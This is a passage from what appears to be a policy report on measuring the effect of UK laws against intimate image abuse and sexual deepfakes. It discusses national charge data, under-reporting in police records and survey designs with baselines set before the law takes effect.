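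The first row needs national data because no single force has enough cases. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between charge rates of 4 and 6 per cent, a researcher needs about 1,900 finished cases of each kind. The West Midlands force recorded 199 base offences in two years. The courts already give the base offence its own code, according to another answer, *Intimate Image Abuse*, so the Ministry of Justice could publish convictions for it beside those for the purpose-based offences. But when asked for charge figures, the ONS (2025) said it did not hold them and suggested trying the CPS.

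The amount of abuse is harder to measure, and police records cannot measure it because most victims of sexual offences never contact the police. In the ONS's crime survey, only 6.3 per cent of people who had experienced indecent exposure or unwanted touching in the past year had reported it. If that share doubled, the recorded number of these offences would double even if no more were committed.

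Surveys avoid this problem, and the ONS (2026) already asks children about sexual messages they receive online. A similar survey could ask adults and teenagers whether anyone has shared or threatened to share a fake sexual image of them. The survey would miss images victims have never seen. To estimate private creation, researchers would have to ask people anonymously whether they have made such an image, and combine the answers with traffic to nudification sites and samples from forums where people request pictures. People lie in surveys and can hide their location online, but a fall in all three measures would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

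The survey also has to start before the law takes effect. The delay in starting the English creation offence was long enough to collect a baseline, and Northern Ireland can still collect one. If its government surveys people now and repeats the questions after any creation offence begins, it can compare the change with that in Scotland, where private creation may still be legal.
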